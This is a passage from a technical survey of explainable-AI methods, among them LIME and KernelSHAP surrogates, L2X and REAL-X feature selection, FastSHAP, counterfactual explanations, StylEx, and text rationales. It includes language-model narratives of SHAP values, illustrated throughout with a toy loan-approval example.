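| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets. A plain linear model did better on the eighth, Ames Housing, presumably because the target was close to linear around the cases being explained. On California Housing, the linear surrogate's near-perfect stability is of little use, since it gives almost the same poor explanation every time.

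On handwritten digits, the neural tree's explanations were more faithful but clearly less stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That may help a developer who runs the method many times and compares the results, but a person who receives only one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

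### Scoring a surrogate on stated inputs

Burger's own proposal, from November 2026, leaves the surrogate alone and changes how researchers report its fidelity. They should first state the distribution of inputs, μ, on which the explanation is supposed to hold. They then measure the average squared disagreement between surrogate and target on new inputs from that distribution, and compare it with the disagreement of a simple reference model r. Burger calls the result Target-Model Skill:

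TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D is the average squared disagreement over μ. The score is R-squared with the reference in place of the target's average output, so a surrogate scores 0 if it does as well as the reference and less than 0 if it does worse. For the 50 borderline points, Burger's surrogates scored 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point being explained.

The two linear models of the approved applicant's score show why μ has to be stated. One came from her nearest neighbours and the other from KernelSHAP. With the average score as the reference, their results are:

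| Inputs on which the surrogate is scored | Nearest neighbours: −0.2 + 0.7A + 0.5B | KernelSHAP: 0.2 + 0.5A + 0.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| The 100 applicants | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The first surrogate is wrong only about people with neither feature, who make up a quarter of the first group and a tenth of the second. KernelSHAP's surrogate is wrong about everyone with exactly one feature, who make up 60 of the 100 applicants.

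Burger recommends reporting this score separately from two other checks, one for impossible or unusual samples and one for how much the explanation changes when the sampling does. He doesn't set a pass mark, because the acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for. A developer may test a model on strange inputs to find where it fails, while an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her needs an explanation that holds for people who could exist.

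## Training a network to mark or alter the input

LIME and KernelSHAP start from scratch for every decision, and each explanation takes many runs of the target model, often thousands. A lender with a million applications might prefer to do most of the computation once, by training a network on many cases so that it can explain a new one in a single pass. Researchers call such explanations *amortized*, because the computation used in training is spread over all the explanations that follow. Some of these networks mark the parts of the input that mattered, or give each part a score. Others produce an altered input that would have received a different decision.

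### Selecting a few features

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) presented L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The *selector* receives the whole input and picks k features. The *predictor* receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and is trained to reproduce the output of the model being explained. If it succeeds, the selected features should contain the information that the output depends on.

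L2X looks for the selector that maximises the *mutual information* between the selected features, X_S, and the target's output, Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log ( p(X_S, Y) / (p(X_S) × p(Y)) ) ]

Here p stands for probability and E for the average over all cases. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the lender approves a quarter of them, and the uncertainty about a decision is 0.81 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.) Someone who learns only whether the applicant has a steady income still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, because the lender always rejects applicants without a steady income and approves half of those with one. Steady income alone therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about the decision, while the two features together provide all 0.81.

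To calculate this for a realistic model, a researcher would need to know how likely each output is given only the selected features. Nobody knows that, so the predictor, *q*, estimates it:

I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[ log q(Y | X_S) ] + constant

The two sides are equal only when the predictor's estimates are exactly right. Training both networks to increase the right-hand side raises a lower limit on the mutual information. Training a network requires small, gradual adjustments, but a feature is either selected or not. During training, L2X therefore gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, with random noise that pushes most weights close to 0 or 1. After training, it selects the k features with the highest scores.

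Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a target network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. L2X selected ten words from each review, and when the target was given only those words, it made its original judgment more than 90% of the time. People who read only the ten words agreed with the target on 84.4% of reviews. In another test, the target distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. Given only the four patches L2X selected from each image's 49, it gave its original answer 95.8% of the time. On simpler artificial data, L2X explained 10,000 cases faster than LIME or KernelSHAP, even counting its training time.

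### When the selection gives away the answer

The predictor receives both the values of the selected features and their identities, and the selector uses the whole input to choose them. Suppose L2X has to explain each of the lender's decisions with one feature. The selector could compute the decision, then encode it by marking steady income for every approval and payment record for every refusal.

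| Applicant | Decision | Feature marked | Chance of approval, given only that feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income, missed payments | Declined | Missed payments | 0% |
| Steady income, missed payments | Declined | Missed payments | 0% |
| No steady income, clean record | Declined | Clean record | 50% |
| Steady income, clean record | Approved | Steady income | 50% |

Once the predictor learns that a mark on income means approval and a mark on payment record means refusal, it can recover all four decisions without using any of the values. But the third applicant, whom the lender refused for lack of a steady income, would receive her clean payment record as the explanation.

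Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training rewards this. If the input fully determines the output, there are at least as many features as classes, and the selector is penalized for each feature it marks, then the best solution marks at most one feature per case, and the choice of feature encodes the class. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only ten possible classes, so each digit can be assigned its own pixel. When they trained L2X to select one pixel, its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

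To expose the code, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. EVAL-X was not trained on the selector's choices, so it could learn to predict only from the pixels' values. Given the same single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

Explanations from joint training also tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury in the blood, is abnormal, a heart scan will help to predict whether the patient survives. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can mark only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, even though it affected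 the prediction.

Chen and colleagues' own tests were less exposed to this problem, because neither the original target nor the human readers had trained alongside the selector. A selector could still do well on those tests by choosing words that suggest the right verdict, even if those words had not led the target to it.

### Training the two networks separately

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, on randomly hidden features. The selector then tries to maximise

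E[ log q(y | selected features) − λ × number of features selected ]

where λ sets the penalty for each feature. The selector can't teach this predictor a code. Shown only a clean payment record, the predictor would put the chance of approval at 50%, whatever the selector was using the mark to signal.

They compared REAL-X with L2X, with an earlier joint method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that they trained jointly as a control. These selectors explained the true labels of the digits. To explain a target model, a researcher would use its outputs instead of the true labels.

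| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X looks especially bad here because the researchers chose, for each method, the setting that used the fewest features while keeping accuracy close to that of a network given the full image. For L2X, that setting used one pixel. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is fairer, and suggests that separate training makes most of the difference.

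EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, which might give REAL-X an advantage, but two radiologists also favoured REAL-X. They looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the marked areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and BASE-X came next with 2.29.

### A stricter definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found that REAL-X can fail in the same way. They say that an explanation *encodes* the output if the choice of features reveals something that the features' values don't:

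p(y | the values of v, and that the selector chose v) ≠ p(y | the values of v)

Here v is the set of marked features. Even a sensible selector can encode. Suppose a selector marks a missing requirement for each refusal and steady income for the approval. The refusals pass the test, because anyone without a steady income or with missed payments is certain to be declined. The approval fails, because only half of the applicants with a steady income are approved, but everyone whose steady income this selector marks is approved. Marking both features for the approved applicant would solve the problem, but a limit of one feature rules that out.

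Puli and colleagues saw this in images made of four patches, where a colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture decided the label, "cat" or "dog". When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it marked the picture that decided the label in every image and never the colour. EVAL-X was not a reliable check either. They proved that only an explanation that doesn't encode can get the highest possible EVAL-X score, but a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable. Below that score, an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding, and a large enough penalty ranks every explanation that encodes below all those that don't. Estimating the penalty requires training more models, and errors in those models can distort the ranking.

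Language models that mark words can have the same fault. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film. A final sentence sometimes told the reader to swap the two. They asked the model to judge the film and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the final sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

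An explainer with access to the true label can leak even more. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the features it marks can then predict the label better than the whole input does, because the explainer can leave out evidence for other labels. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) instead describes a selector that picks a feature, makes a prediction, and then either stops or picks another. If each choice depends only on the features already picked, the marked features include everything that influenced the selection, so the selection can't leak any other information. For the lender's model, the selector might pick income first, stop if the applicant has none, and otherwise pick the payment record.

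### Shapley values in one pass

An explainer can also learn to give every feature a number. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to produce Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The obvious method would be to calculate the values for thousands of cases and train the network to copy them, but that would require the slow calculation that the network is meant to avoid. FastSHAP instead builds KernelSHAP's weighted fit into the training, through this loss:

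L(θ) = E[ ( v(s) − v(0) − Σ φᵢ )² ], summing over the features i in s

Here s is a random set of features, drawn with KernelSHAP's weighting, v(s) is the target's output when only those features are present, and v(0) is its output when none are. φᵢ is the score the network gives feature i, and θ is the network's weights. Each training step takes a case, hides some of its features, and checks whether the scores for the remaining ones add up to the change in the target's output from v(0).

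FastSHAP can also correct the numbers so that they add up to the right total. Suppose the network gives the approved applicant 0.4 for her steady income and 0.3 for her clean record, measured against someone with neither. The total should be 0.8, so FastSHAP adds half of the missing 0.1 to each number, giving 0.45 and 0.35. The true values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the correction moves the second number away from its true value but halves the sum of the squared errors. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this sum.

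The loss doesn't reach zero even for the exact Shapley values. The applicance's income alone raises the score by 0.3, while its Shapley value is 0.5, so the squared error for that set is 0.04. The error for her clean record is also 0.04. Any other pair of numbers that adds up to 0.8 gives a larger total error. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is therefore the exact Shapley values, and the network can learn them without being given any as training targets. FastSHAP also avoids the coding problem, because the sets of features are random and no second network learns to interpret its output.

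On three tabular datasets covering news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per case to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500 runs. Training FastSHAP takes time, however, as the figures for two sets of photographs show.

| Minutes needed | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Train FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
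| Explain 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explain 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |

At these speeds, FastSHAP saves time after explaining about 1,500 images from CIFAR-10 or 135 from Imagenette. KernelSHAP is better for explaining only a few decisions.

True Shapley values for images take too long to calculate, so the researchers checked how well each method ranked the parts of an image. When they removed the highest-ranked parts first, accuracy fell fastest with FastSHAP's ranking. When they started with an empty image and added the highest-ranked parts first, a version of KernelSHAP did better, averaging 0.86 accuracy on CIFAR-10 against FastSHAP's 0.78.

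By default, FastSHAP also uses a third network, which imitates the target when some features are hidden. It estimates the target's expected output given the visible features, so a feature can get credit for what it reveals about another, as the payslip did for steady income. The guarantee about exact values covers only the kinds of case in the training data, so an applicant unlike any of them may get inaccurate values without warning. KernelSHAP, by contrast, runs the target again for each new person.

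Newer work applies the idea to models that take a lot of computation to run. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses FastSHAP on models that answer questions about images, because sampling could take thousands of runs per question. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains one explainer for networks whose inputs are functions over a region of space, and combines several grid resolutions in training so that the explainer isn't limited to one. Unlike FastSHAP, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) first calculates reliable Shapley estimates for a set of texts, then trains a language model to predict them. This is simpler, but it adds the computation needed for those estimates.

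### The smallest change that would have been enough

Marks and numbers don't tell an applicant what she would have needed for approval. A counterfactual explanation does. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding one by searching for an altered input that gets the wanted output with as little change as possible:

argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

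Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the wanted output, and d the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises changes to the input. In practice, the explainer repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

In this table, the target score is 1.0 and each changed feature adds 1 to the distance. The refused applicant who has a steady income needs only a clean record. The applicant who lacks a steady income and a clean record needs both, and her case shows why λ has to increase.

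| Change | New score | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | **0.64** | 1.92 | 3.20 |
| Steady income | 0.5 | 1.25 | **1.75** | 2.25 |
| Clean record | 0.3 | 1.49 | 2.47 | 3.45 |
| Both | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

With λ at 3, the search selects only a steady income, and the lender would still refuse her. The explainer can detect this mistake by running the target on the altered input.

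The result depends heavily on how the explainer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies. A change of £1,000 then counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

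They showed what can go wrong with other distances by training a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the closest input that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. After they adjusted for how much each feature varies, the same student would have needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

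### Counterfactuals that don't help

The Black students in that table all received counterfactuals that changed their race to white. This shows an auditor that the prediction depends on race, but the students can do nothing with it. The same network's counterfactuals for white students never changed their race. An auditor cannot conclude that race is irrelevant when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the features that matter.

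An applicant can't undo missed payments, and raising her income may take a long time if it requires a new career. An explainer can hold certain features fixed, but someone has to decide which ones, and the right choice may differ from person to person.

Several equally small changes to the input may also lead to the same decision. If the lender accepted a guarantor in place of a clean record, the applicant with a steady income could be approved with either one. An explainer that mentions only the clean record might leave her waiting years for one, even though her sister would have signed as guarantor. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals. Their search starts from random points and can end in different places, so it often finds more than one.

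For images, the smallest change that alters a network's answer is usually useless as an explanation. Researchers who study *adversarial examples* look for tiny alterations that make a network misclassify a picture, and many networks will change their answer after an alteration that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues point out that this search is mathematically the same as the search for a counterfactual. The altered picture does get a different label, so the counterfactual is true, but people learn nothing from looking at it. They suspect that such pictures lie just outside the range of real images, and conclude that an altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original.

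Text raises a similar problem, because changing words at random seldom leaves a sensible sentence. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method by David Martens and Foster Provost that removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels it "adult". The resulting explanation is readable, but the method can't add words, so it can't show what a page would need to contain to get a label.

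### Generators that draw the alternative

One way to keep the altered picture realistic is to train a network to draw it. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, describes StylEx, which uses an image generator whose internal settings tend to control separate visible traits, such as the shape of an animal's ears.

During training, one network converts a photograph into a compact code, and the generator uses this code and the target's output to redraw the photograph. A third network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic images. StylEx also penalises the generator if the target's output for the redrawn image differs from its output for the original. Without this penalty, the generator might leave out a detail that people hardly notice but the target relies on.

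StylEx then changes each setting in both directions on many images and records the effect on the target's output. It keeps the setting with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that this setting explains, and repeats the process on the rest. To explain a single photograph, it can show several copies, each with one trait altered.

The main experiment tested whether changing up to ten of these traits could reverse the target's decision on 1,000 random images. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on a generator trained without the target.

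| What the target classifies | Decisions reversed, generator trained without the target | Decisions reversed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender of faces | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age of faces | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, an ordinary generator did almost as well. Training the generator with the target model mattered most for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the decision can depend on small details. The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, so it could not show what disease looks like. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that StylEx needed 40 traits to reverse 94% of the decisions, which is a lot to take in.

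The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the traits. Participants saw two animations of one trait, then picked which of two more animations showed the same trait. They were right between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the subject, against 50% for guessing. Other participants described the traits in a few words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the trait with the most effect on perceived age. This could tell a developer that the target uses glasses as a sign of age. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the target's decisions. It therefore shows that people can recognise the traits, but not that they understood the target any better.

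StylEx needs a new generator for each target, and someone has to look at the traits and name them. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists these as StylEx's main drawbacks. Many later systems use *diffusion models*, which create an image by removing noise step by step. One such system, ACE, starts with the kind of alteration that fools a network and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a change that people can recognise.

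Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that existing diffusion methods are fragile because they need a classifier that still works on noisy, half-finished images. Their system builds the classifier into the generator and has it work through named concepts, which users can switch on and off. This gives users more control, but it appears to suit people designing a new classifier better than those who need to explain an existing one. Other recent work is still at an early stage. *CounterFlow* (2026), for example, tests its generator only on handwritten digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10, so its results may not carry over to medical scans.

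In medicine, it can be hard to tell what a generated image reveals about the target. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that the image may reflect the generator's biases as well as the target's decision. Suppose most of the enlarged hearts in the training X-rays belonged to patients with pacemakers. A generator trained to turn a healthy X-ray into a diseased one might enlarge the heart and add a pacemaker. The target's output would change, but a doctor could not tell whether the heart, the pacemaker or both had caused it. Altering one trait at a time, as StylEx does, would show which only if the generator had learned to draw a large heart without a pacemaker.

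## Training a second model to give reasons in words

A doctor who is shown an altered X-ray has to work out what changed and whether it mattered. A sentence such as "because the heart is enlarged" names the feature directly, and anyone can read it. DARPA's programme suggested generating such sentences with a second network, built like the ones that caption photographs. Captioning networks learn from sentences that people wrote. People can write down what they see in a picture or why they would have braked, but nobody can write down why a particular neural network did what it did, so the training examples can only contain human reasons.

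### Naming a bird and justifying the name

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system for explaining an image classifier in words. The classifier recognised 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. A second network writes the explanation one word at a time. At each step it receives the words written so far, the species the classifier chose, and the 8,192 numbers the classifier computed just before choosing it. This network learned from 11,788 photographs, each with five sentences by people who described the bird but had not been asked why it belonged to its species.

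Two pressures shape the sentences. One is the usual pressure on a captioning network, which has to predict each word of a human description. This makes the sentence fit the picture, but it may not help to identify the bird. A large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for naming what distinguishes the species, such as the grebe's red eye. During training, the network writes a whole sentence, and a separate classifier tries to guess the species from the sentence alone. In outline, training minimises

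−log p(human sentence | picture, species) − λ × p(correct species | generated sentence)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. The sentence classifier was right about only 22% of human descriptions, but guessing would give 0.5%, and it was good enough to guide the training.

Two experienced bird watchers then ranked five versions of the system on 91 photographs, according to which sentence best explained the classification.

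| What the text network received | Reward for distinguishing the species | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and species | Yes | 2.78 |
| Species only | No | 2.92 |
| Picture and species | No | 2.97 |
| Picture only | No | 3.11 |
| Picture only | Yes | 3.22 |

The full system ranked first, but the differences are small, given that random ranking would give every version an average rank of 3. The second-ranked version did not use the image and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species.

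Neither pressure depends on how the classifier recognised the bird. If the classifier had identified grebes by the water around them, the text network could still have earned its reward by mentioning the red eye. Some of the words also come from the species label rather than the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the sentence included colours the swallow didn't have.

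Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They distinguished *introspection*, which explains how a model reaches its output, from *justification*, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who don't know how image classifiers work. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), splits each sentence into phrases and uses another model to search the picture for what each phrase describes. This can catch a mention of a red belly that isn't there, but not a mention of a visible red eye that the classifier ignored.

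### What a player might have said

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues applied the idea to an agent, whose decisions depend on what it expects to happen next. They used the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. An earlier phase of the project, described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), had used artificial sentences built from a grammar. This time they recorded 60 people playing the game. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained the move aloud, and players could correct the automatic transcript. This produced explanations for more than 2,000 moves.

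A network then learned to translate the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence, much as other networks translate between languages. One version received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog and tended to write short reasons, such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." Another received the whole board and wrote longer ones that seemed to reflect planning ahead.

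Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences *rationales*. They define a rationale as a sentence that justifies an action in the way a person might, and it need not reveal how the agent really decided. They defend this approach by arguing that people also communicate well by giving plausible motives for what they do, and that rationales are quick to produce and easy to understand. They accept that some uses would need a more technical explanation as well.

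In their first study, 128 people watched five moves and rated three rationales for each. One came from the network, one was a random sentence from the recordings, and one was a human sentence that three researchers had picked as the best. The network's rationales scored well above the random ones, but below the human ones, for inspiring confidence, seeming human, justifying the move and helping people understand it.

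In the second study, 65 people compared the network's two styles. The whole-board style gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, and the other style gave 15 more confidence. If a robot had just made a mistake, 46 people would want the whole-board style from it and 17 would want the other. One participant explained that the whole-board style would help to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning.

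These rationales couldn't have served that purpose, because human players made the moves in the studies, so there was no agent's reasoning to describe. Ehsan and colleagues had also found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only a small part of the board. People preferred whole-board rationales, but these could more easily be wrong about such an agent, since they might mention a distant log that the agent had never received as input.

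### Tying the words to the controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to make the sentences depend on the target, a network that predicts a car's acceleration and change of direction from dashboard video. The network divides each frame into 240 regions and gives each an *attention* weight. The weights add up to 1, and a region with almost no weight has almost no influence on the output.

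The reasons came from people who watched 6,984 videos of human drivers, more than 77 hours in all. Each imagined being a driving instructor and typed what the driver did ("The car slows down") and, separately, why ("because it is about to merge with the busy highway").

Kim and colleagues compared three text generators, all of which received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of direction. The *rationalizing* generator chose for itself which regions to look at. The *strongly aligned* one had to use the controller's attention weights. The *weakly aligned* one chose its own weights but paid a penalty during training for departing from the controller's:

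penalty = λ × Σ cᵢ × log(cᵢ / gᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the controller's weight on region i and gᵢ is the generator's. If the weights are equal in every region, the penalty is zero. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on a traffic light and 0.2 on the road, and the generator does the reverse. The sum is then about 0.83, and training pushes the generator's attention towards the light.

In one video, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalizing generator missed that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right. Over the whole test, the difference was much less clear. Three judges rated each generator's reasons for 250 video clips. A majority accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned generator's reasons, 64.0% of the rationalizing generator's and 62.4% of the strongly aligned generator's, a gap of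 nine clips between best and worst. An automatic comparison with the human-written reasons favoured both aligned generators somewhat more.

The judges rated whether a reason was right for the scene, not whether the controller had used it, so their ratings don't show whether alignment made the explanations more faithful. A generator that ignored the controller could do well by giving the reasons a sensible driver would have had. Alignment also constrains the explanations only loosely, because a single region may contain both a red light and a braking truck, and a sentence about either would satisfy the penalty. Some regions that receive attention have no effect on the output. Kim and colleagues noted that an earlier method for filtering these out removed about 60% of the highlighted area, and left its use in their system to future work.

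### A reason that fits the decision

A model trained on human reasons produces a rationale that resembles what a person might have said about the same decision. An introspective explanation has to depend on what the target model computed, so it would have to change if the target had reached the same decision for a different reason, while the rationale could stay the same.

Suppose the lender's form also asks how long applicants have lived at their address, which the scoring model ignores. The lender trains a text network on old refusal letters by loan officers, many of whom distrusted people who had just moved. The lender declines the applicant with a steady income and missed payments, who moved six months ago, and the network generates the explanation, "We declined your application because you have lived at your current address for less than a year." Her move did not affect her score, which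 would still have been 0.5 after ten years at the same address. The explanation is plausible only because she did move recently and a loan officer might well have given that reason.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise this sentence, because it only compares the network's words with the officers' letters. A training signal that did so would have to run the target again. Blaming a feature implies that the score would have been better without the problem, so the network could earn a reward for the improvement:

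reward = f(x with the blamed features changed) − f(x)

| Reason given to the applicant | Her score after the change | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recent move | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Recent move and missed payments | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A small penalty for each feature cited would make the second reason score higher than the third, and would stop the network from citing every feature on the form. For the applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record, citing her income would score 0.3, citing her payments 0.1, and citing both 0.8, which is the most useful answer for her. Hendricks and colleagues had already shown how to train a text network on a reward for whole sentences, so the lender could use their technique with this reward instead of the species guess. The lender would also need a reliable way to identify the features cited in a sentence.

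A reward could instead depend on whether the explanation helps somebody predict the target's other decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this as a test for language models that explain their own answers. Five other models read an explanation and predict how the model that wrote it will answer when the question changes. About 15% of the explanations from two small models were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong, compared with about 7% for the most advanced models.

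### Reasons as training labels

The lender could also collect reasons and decisions together and train one model to produce both. In *TED*, a project at IBM, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) compare this to training a new loan officer. A supervisor approves or rejects past applications, giving a reason for each decision, such as "insufficient salary", and the new officer learns to do the same.

One simple method merges each decision with its reason into a single label. The model chooses among labels such as "reject, insufficient salary" and "reject, too much existing debt" instead of just "approve" and "reject". Any standard classifier can learn this, and the program splits the label in two before showing it to the user. The reasons can be in whatever terms the audience understands. An auditor can read the complete list of possible reasons in advance, because the model never produces a new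 one. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply a reason for every training example.

Hind and colleagues had no dataset with reasons, so they made two. For noughts and crosses, they labelled 4,520 positions using four rules applied in order: win, block, threaten or take an empty square. A small network trained only on the moves chose the right one 96.5% of the time. When trained on the reasons too, it chose the right move 97.4% of the time and gave both the right move and the right reason 96.3% of the time.

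The other dataset contained about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit. Hind and colleagues took the reasons from two short rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy. Where a rule's prediction differed from what the borrower had done, they changed the record to match the rule. A random forest then gave the right reason 99.4% of the time, and its accuracy on the decisions rose from 99.2% to 99.6%. They acknowledge that these figures may be artificially high. The forest was learning simple rules from data altered to fit them, whereas loan officers disagree with each other and are sometimes inconsistent in their own decisions.

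Even a perfect score would only show that the model gives the reason the supervisor would have given. Suppose most applicants with insufficient salaries live in a few postcodes. The model could learn to produce "reject, insufficient salary" from the postcode. The reason would usually be correct about the applicant, but it wouldn't describe how the model had decided. Training on labels doesn't penalise this, because the label is right.

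### Putting attributions into prose

Language models can now write fluent reasons without special training. Researchers often keep these reasons tied to the model being explained by giving the language model an attribution to describe. In *Explingo* (2024), an early example, a language model called the Narrator receives the name, value and SHAP contribution of each feature and turns them into a short text. A separate Grader scores the text.

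SHAP measures how each input affects the target's output, and the language model only has to put the results into words. For the applicant with a steady income and missed payments, the SHAP values are +0.2 for her income and −0.2 for her payments, measured against the average of the four kinds of applicant. A correct narrative would be that her income helped her and her payment record counted against her.

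*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts three kinds of error in the narratives a language model writes. A rank error puts the features in the wrong order of importance, a sign error reverses the direction of an effect, and a value error misquotes the input. One narrative about a student had all three, including a value error that gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4.

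Their remedy is a loop in which a language model extracts the claims from a narrative, an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table, and the Narrator rewrites the text to correct any errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five language models they tested, three rounds reduced the number of narratives with errors by 90%.

Sign errors are especially harmful in a refusal. For the applicant above, a sign error could lead to a letter giving her steady income as a reason for the refusal, which would fit the decision but contradict the SHAP values. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education for 100 people in each of four datasets. The language models sometimes made plausible but false statements.

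Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that the narratives differed between demographic groups, even though the target models never received protected attributes such as sex, age or race. When the prompt disclosed these attributes, the language models gave some groups less explanation or used a more negative tone, particularly for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Withholding the attributes removed most of this difference. Differences in accuracy remained because certain feature values tended to trigger false statements and were more common in some groups. Using a more accurate language model eliminated these differences. An explainer can therefore treat people unequally in ways that its target does not, and an audit of the target alone would not detect this.

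In medicine, *NEURON* (2026) reports that its narratives covered factors that made up 94% of the total size of the SHAP values. The narratives scored 0.807 on a set of criteria for human understanding, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP values. Coverage is a weaker test than He and Martens' comparison, since a narrative can mention every important factor and still get the direction of one factor's effect wrong.

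He and Martens call a narrative faithful if it matches the SHAP table, and they assume that the table is faithful to the target. A narrative can therefore pass their test and still mislead. An accurate report that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 0.2 could make her think that a clean record would add about 0.2, when it would add 0.5. The prompt can also introduce a mismatch. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their language models the averages for accepted applicants, and one narrative told a borrower that his 48-month loan was much longer than their average of about 18 months. SHAP usually measures from the average over accepted and rejected applicants together, so the narrative may compare the borrower with a different group than the SHAP value does.

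### Making the words part of the decision

Some recent driving systems give the language model very little information. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model decides whether the passenger should get an explanation of the car's action. It receives the passenger's request, a short description of the action, and a summary of the scene, but nothing about how the driving agent chose the action. Its instructions call for an explanation when the action conflicts with the request "for a clear safety reason". Hard braking for no visible reason doesn't meet that condition, though it may be when a passenger most wants an explanation.

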